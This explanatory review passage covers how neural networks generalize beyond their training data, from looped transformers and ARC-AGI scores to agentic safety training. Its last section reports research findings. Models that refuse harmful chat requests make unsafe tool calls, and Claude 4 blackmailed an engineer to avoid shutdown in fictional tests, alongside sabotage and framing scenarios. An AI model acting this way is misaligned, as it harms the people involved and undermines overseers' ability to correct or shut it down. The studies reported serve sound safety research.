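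Stronger inductive biases can avoid these errors on a narrower task. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a looped transformer to evaluate expressions in which brackets show the order of every operation. In each loop, the network finds the most deeply nested brackets, computes their contents and replaces each group with its value. In arithmetic modulo 10, ((2 + 3) × 4) becomes (5 × 4) and then 0. The network stops when no brackets are left.

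The design specifies this procedure, but the network still has to learn how to carry it out, for example that an opening bracket adds 1 to the nesting depth and a closing bracket subtracts 1. The design also restricts internal values to a few exact settings, so small errors can't accumulate. The version for true-or-false logic has 280 learnable parameters.

Ito and colleagues trained the network on expressions with one or two levels of nesting. It then correctly answered all 100 test problems at each depth from 3 to 30. They gave ordinary looped transformers the same training, tried three ways of representing word positions, and told these networks how many loops to run. The table shows the range of scores across the three versions. ListOps consists of nested operations on lists of digits, such as finding the largest.

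| Task | Random guessing | Constrained design, depth 10 | Ordinary looped, depth 2 | Ordinary looped, depth 3 | Ordinary looped, depth 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic | 10% | 100% | 73–100% | 10–23% | 0–5% |
| True-or-false logic | 50% | 100% | 98–100% | 50–61% | 12–48% |
| ListOps | 10% | 100% | 97–100% | 37–43% | 7–12% |

The scores for ordinary looped transformers on arithmetic and ListOps are uncertain because only one of five runs per version learned the training problems well enough to count. All three versions learned the logic task's training problems more often, but they failed to generalize there too.

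These failures are compatible with Kohli and colleagues' successes. Their looped networks also failed to extrapolate when they had learned only two-step chains, and the longest extrapolations came after training on 12 steps or more. An ordinary looped transformer seems to need a range of depths in its training data to learn a step it can repeat. The constrained design needs much less data because its structure already contains most of the method.

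This also makes the design less widely useful. Ito and colleagues say that it can't find the structure of an expression without brackets. Few deployment inputs come with brackets that show exactly how to process them. They also say that the design doesn't directly support long addition, where a carried digit can affect every column to its left.

### Built-in symmetry and data augmentation

Looping builds in the assumption that every step follows the same rule. Altabaa and colleagues compare it to the symmetries that designers build into networks for images and physical systems. A network is invariant to a change to its input if its answer stays the same, and equivariant if its answer changes in the corresponding way. If a tissue slide is turned by 90°, a network's answer to whether it contains a tumour should stay the same, while its outline of the tumour should turn with the slide.

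The alternative is data augmentation, in which a developer trains an ordinary network on altered copies of each example. For the slides, this means including all four orientations. Suppose f(x) is a network's tumour score for slide x, and R turns a slide by 90°. A network with built-in invariance could report the average over the four orientations:

F(x) = [f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)] / 4

Turning the slide only changes the order of the four terms, so F(Rx) = F(x) for every possible picture. Augmentation trains an ordinary network to give similar scores to the four copies of each training slide, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores will agree on slides from a hospital that uses a different stain. Computing F requires running the network four times, and a developer could use the same computation for a larger network or longer training.

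Augmentation should be a good substitute for a different architecture when the possible changes to the input are few and easy to produce, such as the four orientations of a slide. It is a weaker substitute when the possible changes are unlimited, such as the length of a chain, because a dataset can't include them all.

In Lengyel and colleagues' day-and-night experiment, the light-insensitive layer added more than 11 points at night even when the training photographs had randomly varied brightness, contrast and colour. Augmentation alone had therefore not given the network everything the layer provided, though a much larger dataset might have narrowed the gap.

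A symmetry that doesn't fit the task causes errors that more data can't correct. If a digit recogniser gives the same answer when a picture is turned upside down, it can't tell a 6 from a 9. A developer who introduced this symmetry through augmentation could remove the rotated copies and retrain the same network, but one who built it into the architecture would have to change the design.

### Driving as conditions change

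Architecture can also matter when no rule continues past the training range. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained networks to steer a car and control its speed in a simulator made from real recordings. The main training data was 14 drives on rural roads, all on dry summer days with other cars as the only traffic. Test conditions differed from these drives in one, two or three of five factors: scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether the car met other cars or animals.

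The researchers compared networks of similar size. A fully connected network, which has no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, succeeded 36.9% of the time on average across the unfamiliar conditions. A convolutional network reached 40.4% and a vision transformer 57.2%. The researchers also trained small transformers on features from DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2, three models pretrained on large image collections, without changing the pretrained models. The table gives success rates by the number of changed factors for all but the fully connected network.

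| Driving network | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Convolutional | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Transformer with DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

The convolutional network and the plain transformer both succeeded 100% of the time in the training conditions, so a test in familiar conditions would not have shown a difference between them. Wenzel and colleagues similarly found that models with nearly identical in-distribution accuracy can have very different OOD accuracy. It is less clear why the transformer had an advantage. The convolutional network pooled its features over the whole image before choosing a steering angle. That makes it less sensitive to where things are, which is useful for naming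 an object but possibly harmful for following a road.

Pretrained features helped more than the choice of architecture. The transformer was 17 points better than the convolutional network, and features from the pretrained models added another 27 to 31 points. This second gain combines the effects of those models' size, design and data, so it can't be credited to data alone. The pretrained features also made the networks slower. Adding BLIP-2 features increased the transformer's time per decision from about 17 milliseconds to about 2.4 seconds, far too long for a simulator that runs at 30 frames per second.

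The type of change mattered more than the number of changes. Switching from rural to urban roads and switching from day to night each lowered success by about 31% on average, compared with 10% for meeting animals instead of cars and 7% for rain. Switching to urban roads and night together lowered it by about 29%, slightly less than either change alone. Some combinations of season and time of day were much worse: switching from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered success by 81%.

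Mallak and Maalouf also kept the transformer the same and changed its training conditions. Each network in the next table trained on five rural daytime drives.

| Training conditions | All unfamiliar conditions | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summer, dry | 52.4% | 65.5% | 50.0% | 36.3% |
| Winter, snow | 50.9% | 98.0% | 49.1% | 40.5% |
| Spring, dry | 45.4% | 77.0% | 40.6% | 27.7% |

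The choice of season changed the overall average by up to seven points. The researchers counted changes from each network's own training conditions, so the three networks faced different tests in the column that includes winter's 98.0%. The overall averages are a safer comparison.

The paper reports that increasing the number of drives from 5 to 14 raised success by 11.8 points, but the five drives took place in spring and the 14 in summer. When all the drives were in summer, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%. A single autumn drive gave 51.5%, better than five spring drives. In these experiments, changing the architecture from convolutional to transformer helped more than nearly tripling the number of drives or choosing a better season.

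Even with strong pretrained features, adding new training conditions helped where the network was weakest. With BLIP-2 features and only rural summer days in training, success on urban summer days was 60.6%. It rose to 70.1% after the researchers added rural summer nights, although the training data still contained no urban roads. When they added urban summer days as well, success on urban roads with animals was 87.5%, compared with 63.6% for the network trained on rural days alone. Success in the original training conditions fell by less than two points.

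### Why ordinary language benchmarks show little difference

The large effects of looping are consistent with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that replacing Llama with Mamba hardly changed the relation between losses on different texts. Neither of those networks reuses its layers, so the comparison didn't test looping. The benchmarks also consisted mostly of exam questions and everyday situations, which rarely require a longer chain of steps than web text contains. Two architectures can learn the same things from the same text and still differ on a 20-step chain, which none of these benchmarks includes.

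A benchmark that tests both knowledge and reasoning can also hide an architecture's effects, because a gain in one could largely cancel a loss in the other. Kohli and colleagues report that Saunshi and colleagues trained looped and ordinary language models with the same number of stages on 250 billion tokens. The looped models had a stronger bias towards reasoning but were worse at memorising facts and predicting text. The weaker memorisation is plausible because a looped model has fewer parameters in which to store facts.

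Looping is less attractive for general language models because of the computation it requires. Running a model's layers four times takes about as much computation as running a model four times as large once. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model usually performs better when both have the same training budget. The paper presents its own language model, Loopie, as an exception. Loopie has 20 billion parameters and applies each layer twice, and it reportedly outperforms an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model by a substantial margin. The researchers matched the two models by training time, but Loopie performed about 1.4 times as much computation because it used the hardware more efficiently. The comparison is useful to a developer with similar hardware, but it comes from Loopie's own developers and doesn't show that looping performs better with equal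 computation.

It is also uncertain whether large looped language models use their loops to work through a problem step by step. Kohli and colleagues cite one analysis of Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, that found little evidence of such reasoning in its internal representations. Another analysis of Huginn found measurable differences between the internal states that led to correct answers and those that led to wrong ones. Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, conjecture a different benefit, that looping helps training continue past simple patterns to rarer and more complex ones. In their toy experiment, a looped network's accuracy on the more complex sequences rose from 45% to 55% late in training, while a network without loops stopped improving early.

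## Reasoning problems unlike the training examples

Most language models work through long problems using chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out steps as text instead of looping through their layers. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a longer solution gets more computation.

Developers strengthen this ability with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as the results of sums or programs. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the steps in its correct attempts more likely. A model that learned general steps could combine them to solve problems unlike its training examples.

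### Chain-of-thought on unfamiliar puzzles

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that chain-of-thought mostly reproduces patterns from training. If so, its success should depend on how far a problem is from the training data, not on the model's architecture or size. Nobody can measure that distance for a model with unknown training data, so they trained models from scratch on artificial puzzles.

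Each puzzle consists of a string of letters and a list of transformations. The main experiments used two transformations, "rotate" and "shift". Rotate moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. Shift moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. When a puzzle had two transformations, the model had to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

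The models solved every puzzle that used a familiar pair of transformations. The table shows what happened with pairs that were missing from training.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
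| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In each case, the models seem to have applied the pair of transformations from training that was most similar to the one requested. Given APPLE and two shifts, a model would correctly write PPLEA but then rotate it to CCYRN instead of shifting it to PLEAP. In the last two rows, the models did the steps in the order used in training instead of the one requested, but their answers were still right because the order of these two transformations doesn't affect the result.

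This is a severe case of the missing combinations that Uselis and colleagues studied in pictures. With only two transformations, leaving out shift–shift means that every training example that starts with a shift ends with a rotation. A model can then ignore the second instruction after a shift without making any mistakes in training. As with the pictures, more variety might help, such as training on most of the pairs from ten transformations. The experiment shows that writing out steps doesn't prevent a model from learning a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence about models that have learned from varied combinations.

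Changes in length caused failures too. Models trained on four-letter strings failed even on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to match the training length. Models trained on puzzles with a single number of steps failed on puzzles with a different number. Raising the share of one-step puzzles in a dataset of fixed size increased accuracy on one-step puzzles and reduced it on two-step ones.

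Zhao and colleagues changed the format by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the prompt. Insertions hurt performance the most. Changes to the letters or the transformations mattered more than changes to the surrounding words, which is unsurprising because those parts define the puzzle.

When the models failed on unfamiliar transformations, fine-tuning with a share of about 0.015% of data from the new distribution was generally enough for them to generalize quickly. They needed less when the new puzzles were closer to the old ones. Zhao and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models rely on similar patterns in their training data. It also suggests that some of the failures were shallow, since a model that can already do a shift may need only a few examples to learn that one shift can follow another.

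Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for their proposal, in the form of an upper limit on test loss:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × TV + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any set of examples. If the test puzzles never occur in training, TV is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which rules nothing out because no loss can exceed B. Architecture may still matter even though the formula has no term for it, since one network's loss may be much further below the limit than another's.

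### Whether the puzzles represent larger systems

An obvious objection is that these models were small, some with only 62,000 parameters, and had no knowledge of language. Zhao and colleagues partly answered it by training models with up to 3 billion parameters, in both GPT and Llama designs, and finding the same patterns. They also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion). Both had answered the puzzles at random before fine-tuning, and afterward they failed in similar ways to the models trained from scratch.

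That test makes it less likely that size alone would solve the problem, but the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models may have failed because the researchers fine-tuned them on a narrow set of puzzle examples. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can make a model less robust, as Andreassen and colleagues found with image networks. Developers of frontier systems, by contrast, train on many kinds of problem at once and use reinforcement learning as well as worked solutions.

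The length failures also depend on what the training set contained. A model that has seen only four-letter strings has no evidence that length can vary. Altabaa and colleagues trained on problems of many sizes, and their models using ordinary chain-of-thought extrapolated slightly beyond the largest, further than Zhao and colleagues' models did.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that artificial puzzles leave out much of the richness and ambiguity of language, and that failures in real use may be subtler and vary more by task. They also can't measure how far a question is from a commercial model's training data, because companies keep that data secret.

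### What reinforcement learning needs from earlier training

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled what a model had learned before reinforcement learning began. They generated arithmetic word problems in which some quantities depend on others, so they could choose the number of operations separately from the context, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They trained models with 100 million parameters and used different problems for each stage of training. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct.

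In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning with 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@128, the share of problems for which at least one of 128 attempts is right.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, so it made the models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were absent from both stages of training. Reinforcement learning on much easier or much harder problems gave smaller gains or none.

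This is partly because the training algorithm compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward for the same problem, so a problem provides no signal if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If a model makes six attempts and each has a chance p of success, the chance of a mixed result is 1 − p⁶ − (1 − p)⁶. This is 97% when p is 0.5, but only 6% when p is 0.99 and 0.6% when p is 0.001.

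The same mechanism probably explains the second experiment, which tested new contexts. The pretraining data contained problems with 2 to 20 operations in one context but only two-operation problems in another, and Zhang and colleagues varied the number of problems in the second context. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems with 2 to 20 operations, half from each context.

Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the longer reasoning to the second context when that context made up none of the pretraining data, or 0.1% of it. With 1%, the transfer succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. Reinforcement learning included plenty of problems from the second context in every case, but models with too little exposure to that context in pretraining presumably produced too few correct solutions to reinforce.

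The 1% figure was one of a few values tested, not a general threshold. In a 10-billion-token dataset, 1% is about 100 million tokens, which is a large amount of two-step arithmetic data. Zhao and colleagues' models needed a far smaller share of new data, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Fine-tuning shows a model the correct steps, while reinforcement learning only scores the steps the model itself produces.

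Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training between the two stages, using ordinary next-word training on solutions with 11 to 14 operations. They split the same total computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning in five ways, using problems from that range for both. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

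The best way to divide computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on the difficulty of the target problems. For single attempts at problems with 11 to 14 operations, using 80% of the computation for mid-training worked best. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, it was better to use most of it for reinforcement learning. A developer who knows what users will ask can therefore rely more on worked examples that match their questions, and one who expects harder questions has more reason to use reinforcement learning.

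Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised pass@1 on the hardest problems by another 4% to 5%. Information about the steps helped with problems beyond the training range, as it did in Altabaa and colleagues' looped networks. All of these results come from arithmetic problems and a single model size, so they don't show whether a larger model would need less exposure.

### A rule that survives a change of symbols

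Reasoning also requires a model to apply a rule regardless of which symbols appear in it. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks to complete short patterns of arbitrary tokens. If the tokens were ordinary words, the right answer after "cat dog cat sun moon" would be "sun", because the first pattern ends by repeating its first word. After "cat dog dog sun moon", the answer would be "moon".

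A network can find the rule by comparing the third token with the first two. Li and Webb trained some networks on data that allowed an easier method. They divided the tokens into two groups and, during training, used one group only in the first role (cat and sun) and the other only in the second (dog and moon). These networks could identify the rule from the third token's group alone, without comparing tokens. In the test, Li and Webb swapped the roles, so a network that had memorised the groups' original roles would choose the wrong answer.

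With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained on fully divided groups did very well on ordinary test prompts but failed on the swapped ones. With much larger vocabularies, they did well on both. This is likely because memorising the roles of 100 tokens is easy, but memorising the roles of thousands takes longer than learning to compare.

Li and Webb also looked for the rule inside networks trained without the two groups. They calculated the average difference between a network's internal states after the two kinds of pattern, then added that difference to its state while it processed a new prompt. If the network represents the rule separately from the tokens, this should switch its answer to the one the other rule requires. The answer switched in 0% of cases with 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and nearly all with 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the figure for 100 tokens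 from 5% to 95%. Every network was trained on 2 million prompts, so the improvement came from more varied prompts rather than a larger number of them.

Low variety mostly delayed the rule rather than preventing it. The networks with 50 and 100 tokens also developed it when Li and Webb kept training them long after their accuracy had levelled off.

Architecture made little difference on this task. Li and Webb removed several transformer features that seemed useful for such rules, and the answers still switched in 90% to 100% of cases with 10,000 tokens. A plain network without attention, the transformer's mechanism for relating tokens, also reached 100%, but took about twice as many training steps to master the task.

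This is compatible with the large effects of looping on longer chains, because every prompt in the comparison had only five tokens. The plain network can't accept more than 16 tokens.

### ARC-AGI-2 and training on similar puzzles

In the small experiments, models needed training data that covered the parts of a problem. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) similarly argue, based on tests of frontier systems, that reasoning models can reliably automate tasks when the pretraining data covers the subject and a program can check the results. Their organisation, ARC Prize, runs the ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for.

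In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has a different rule, and ARC Prize keeps the official test puzzles private. ARC-AGI-2, the harder version, appeared in March 2025. The best entry in that year's competition, which strictly limited computation, scored 24%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, or 54% with extra code that repeatedly checked and revised its solutions. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

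Architecture can replace much, but not all, of the scale needed for these puzzles. A looped network with 7 million parameters and no pretraining scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Chollet and colleagues think that training on similar puzzles accounts for part of the rise in frontier models' scores. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained the numbers but didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether Google trained on such puzzles deliberately, or how much the training helped.

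*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its next test, describes how developers could match training data to test puzzles on a large scale by generating the data. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the training data would cover the possible rules so densely that a private test puzzle, though new, would resemble many the model had trained on.

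The colour example is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC puzzles. It's weaker evidence that the data included manufactured ones, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and the model could have learned the colours from ordinary web text.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. A model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but it is not given the rules or the goal. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration. It kept 110 others private and made them harder, with different mechanics, so that training on the public games would help less.

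To score each level, the number of actions a person needs is divided by the number the model needs, and the result is squared. If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished ones score zero. A model can therefore score low even if it finishes some levels slowly. Even so, the best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on games that people can solve the first time they see them.

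In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness and 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

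OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which described the gains GPT-5.6 Sol made when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. The Decoder reported that Sol's official score was 7.8%, in a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after each action.

A harness changes neither the training data nor the network, and the same model could play the unfamiliar games well when it kept its reasoning. The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores therefore doesn't measure a failure to generalize to those games. The fairest comparison over time is between the March score of 0.50% and Astra's 62.7% six months later, since both came from a minimal harness without the provider's own memory features.

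A hand-built harness can also help a model on one game but not on another. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness researchers built for a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

### What the rise shows about generalization

The table gives some scores from ARC Prize's list. The list doesn't name the harness for each score, but its figure for GPT-6 comes from the Provider Adapter. The two July scores are from before ARC Prize began reporting results from both harnesses.

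| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| October 17 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

A high score on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles doesn't guarantee a good one on ARC-AGI-3's games. Inkling 2 Small solved about four fifths of the puzzles but scored under 3% on the games. Training that covered the puzzles well and the games poorly could explain the gap. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, so they may simply be harder for a smaller model.

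The main uncertainty about the models near 100% is whether they were trained on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes training on artificial lookalikes as a form of overfitting, and ARC Prize tries to exclude its effect from the official leaderboard "to the extent possible". But ARC Prize can't inspect the companies' training data, and it didn't report whether OpenAI had trained Astra on such games.

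Even if OpenAI did, Astra must have generalized to some degree. ARC Prize designed each game to differ from existing video games and from its other games. It checked for pairs that one program could solve with less than half the code of two separate programs, and treated them as too similar. Astra still had to discover how each private game worked. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it wasn't just trying everything.

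It is harder to say how far this ability extends beyond such games. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that it amounts to human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many real tasks. A clearer test would use a new kind of problem published after a model's training ended. The March tests came close to meeting that condition, and the models scored 0.50% or less, but they were also weaker and had no way to keep their hidden reasoning. The public games had been available for more than five months when Astra appeared.

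## Safety training that fails in new contexts

Developers want models to behave safely in unfamiliar situations as well as solve unfamiliar problems. Safety training shows a model examples of good responses to difficult requests, or rewards it for producing them. For years most of those requests were chat messages, and a good response to a harmful one was a written refusal. Developers now deploy the same models as agents that call tools, for example to send an email or place a trade.

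An agent's inputs include descriptions of its tools, the results they return and often a long record of earlier steps. A model that shouldn't help with a fraudulent payment shouldn't make one either. Because the inputs change but the right behaviour doesn't, this is closer to covariate shift than to concept shift. If the safety training contained no tool use, agentic inputs made up none of its data.

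### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in chat carries over to an agent's actions. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions: one in plain chat, one with tools, and one with tools and extra pressure to comply. They used fixed rules to classify a tool call as unsafe, for example because it left a required approval blank.

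Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat, but when it had tools, it made an unsafe call in 52% of the cases it had refused. Llama-3.1-70B refused 76% in chat and made unsafe calls in 23% of those cases when it had tools. For the other three models, the rate was between 10% and 29%. Command R had the lowest rate, but it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

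The requests in the versions with tools also named specific tools, so the gap reflects both the wording and the tools. The five models are also smaller and older than current frontier systems. Safety reminders in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Compared with neutral instructions, they lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3.

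Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' internal states and found a direction in each model that separates harmful from harmless chat requests. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when the prompt included tools, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool at all. The weaker signal seems to explain the unsafe calls only partly.

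Safety training in the agentic setting can make models much safer as agents. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four safety-trained models as agents, and all four scored poorly on safety. Further safety training in that setting made them much safer, and 84% of the gain remained after subsequent training for helpfulness.

### Training on scenarios like the test

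*Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, is the most detailed public account of a developer fixing this mismatch. A year earlier, Anthropic had tested models as agents in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, the model learned that it was going to be shut down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude 4, then Anthropic's newest model family, sometimes blackmailed him, as did models from other companies.

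Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes: the safety training accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities produced it, or the safety training left a gap. They now think the gap is largely responsible, because the vast majority of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat without tool use. As evidence, they report that better safety data reduced the misbehaviour and that later reinforcement learning reduced it further. These results fit their explanation but don't isolate the absence of tool use as the cause.

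The researchers first tried training data that closely matched three tests of misaligned behaviour: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure, in which an AI system could act unethically to achieve a strong goal. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misaligned behaviour on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

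They then changed the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt during generation, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act openly within established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The model again declined the unethical option in every transcript, but it more often explained its ethical reasons instead of ignoring the opportunity. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and increasing the dataset to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

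A third dataset looked quite unlike the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice, and the model only has to answer. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The model discusses the risks, suggests ways to speed up approval and leaves the threshold to the people responsible. Training on three million tokens of these conversations produced test results as good as training on 85 million tokens of the closely matched scenarios.

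In a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, the model trained on advice also did better than the models trained on matched scenarios. Anthropic saw a similar result in its released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios.

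### How much the responses mattered

The advice dataset differed from the first matched dataset in both its prompts and its responses. Its developers generated each response with extra instructions, then had Claude rewrite it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave. Without that rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%.

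| Prompts used in fine-tuning | Responses used in fine-tuning | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---:|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, 30 million tokens | Correct action | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, 30 million tokens | Correct action, generated with extra instructions | 3% |
| Scenarios like the tests, 85 million tokens | Correct action, generated with extra instructions | 1% |
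| Users asking for advice | Generated with extra instructions | 19% |
| Users asking for advice, 3 million tokens | Generated with extra instructions, then rewritten | 1% |

Better responses made a large difference with both kinds of prompt. A response in which the model just does the assigned task shows the right action but little about why it is right. From such examples, the model could learn to refuse blackmail, or only to carry on as usual in stories of this type. An explanation rules out more of the wrong lessons, as examples from varied kitchens rule out a robot's shortcuts.

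Matching the prompts may still have helped, though. When the researchers generated responses with extra instructions and didn't rewrite them, training on matched scenarios gave 3% and training on advice gave 19%. This comparison favours matching, but it is rough because the matched dataset was much larger and used different instructions. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the tests with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset, so the number of examples is a less likely explanation.

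The missing experiment is to rewrite the responses to the matched scenarios in the same way and compare equal amounts of both datasets. Matched prompts might then produce better results on the original tests. Even so, a low score on those tests would be better evidence of general good behaviour in a model trained on the advice data, because its training did not include similar scenarios.

### Tools and documents in safety training

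Kutasov and colleagues also tried widening the safety training instead of matching it to the tests. In reinforcement learning on harmful chat requests, they kept the users' messages the same but added more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that were never useful for the request. Models trained with some of these altered examples improved faster on the agentic tests than models trained only on simple chats.

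The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* calls the effect substantial, while the detailed results describe it as small but significant. The researchers changed the tool definitions and system prompts together, so the gain can't be credited to the tools alone. Some of the new system prompts described circumstances in which helping might be acceptable, which could also have taught the model to judge requests more carefully. Even so, the result supports having training data cover more of the format of deployment inputs, which requires almost no new data.

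In another experiment, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and stories in which AI systems behave well, with no demonstrations in conversation form. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI system in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

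An independent test of such documents was less encouraging. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose ships for fictional trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter with seven rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, and tested it on cases where the motives conflict.

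GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model the researchers trained, followed the charter in 90% of these cases after training on 190 million tokens of charter-related text. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In ordinary conversation, the two versions showed about the same knowledge and endorsement of the charter, so a chat-based test would have missed the difference in their choices.

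Training on the documents also only partly got the models to follow rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed the documents' examples of AI systems following those two rules and left only descriptions.

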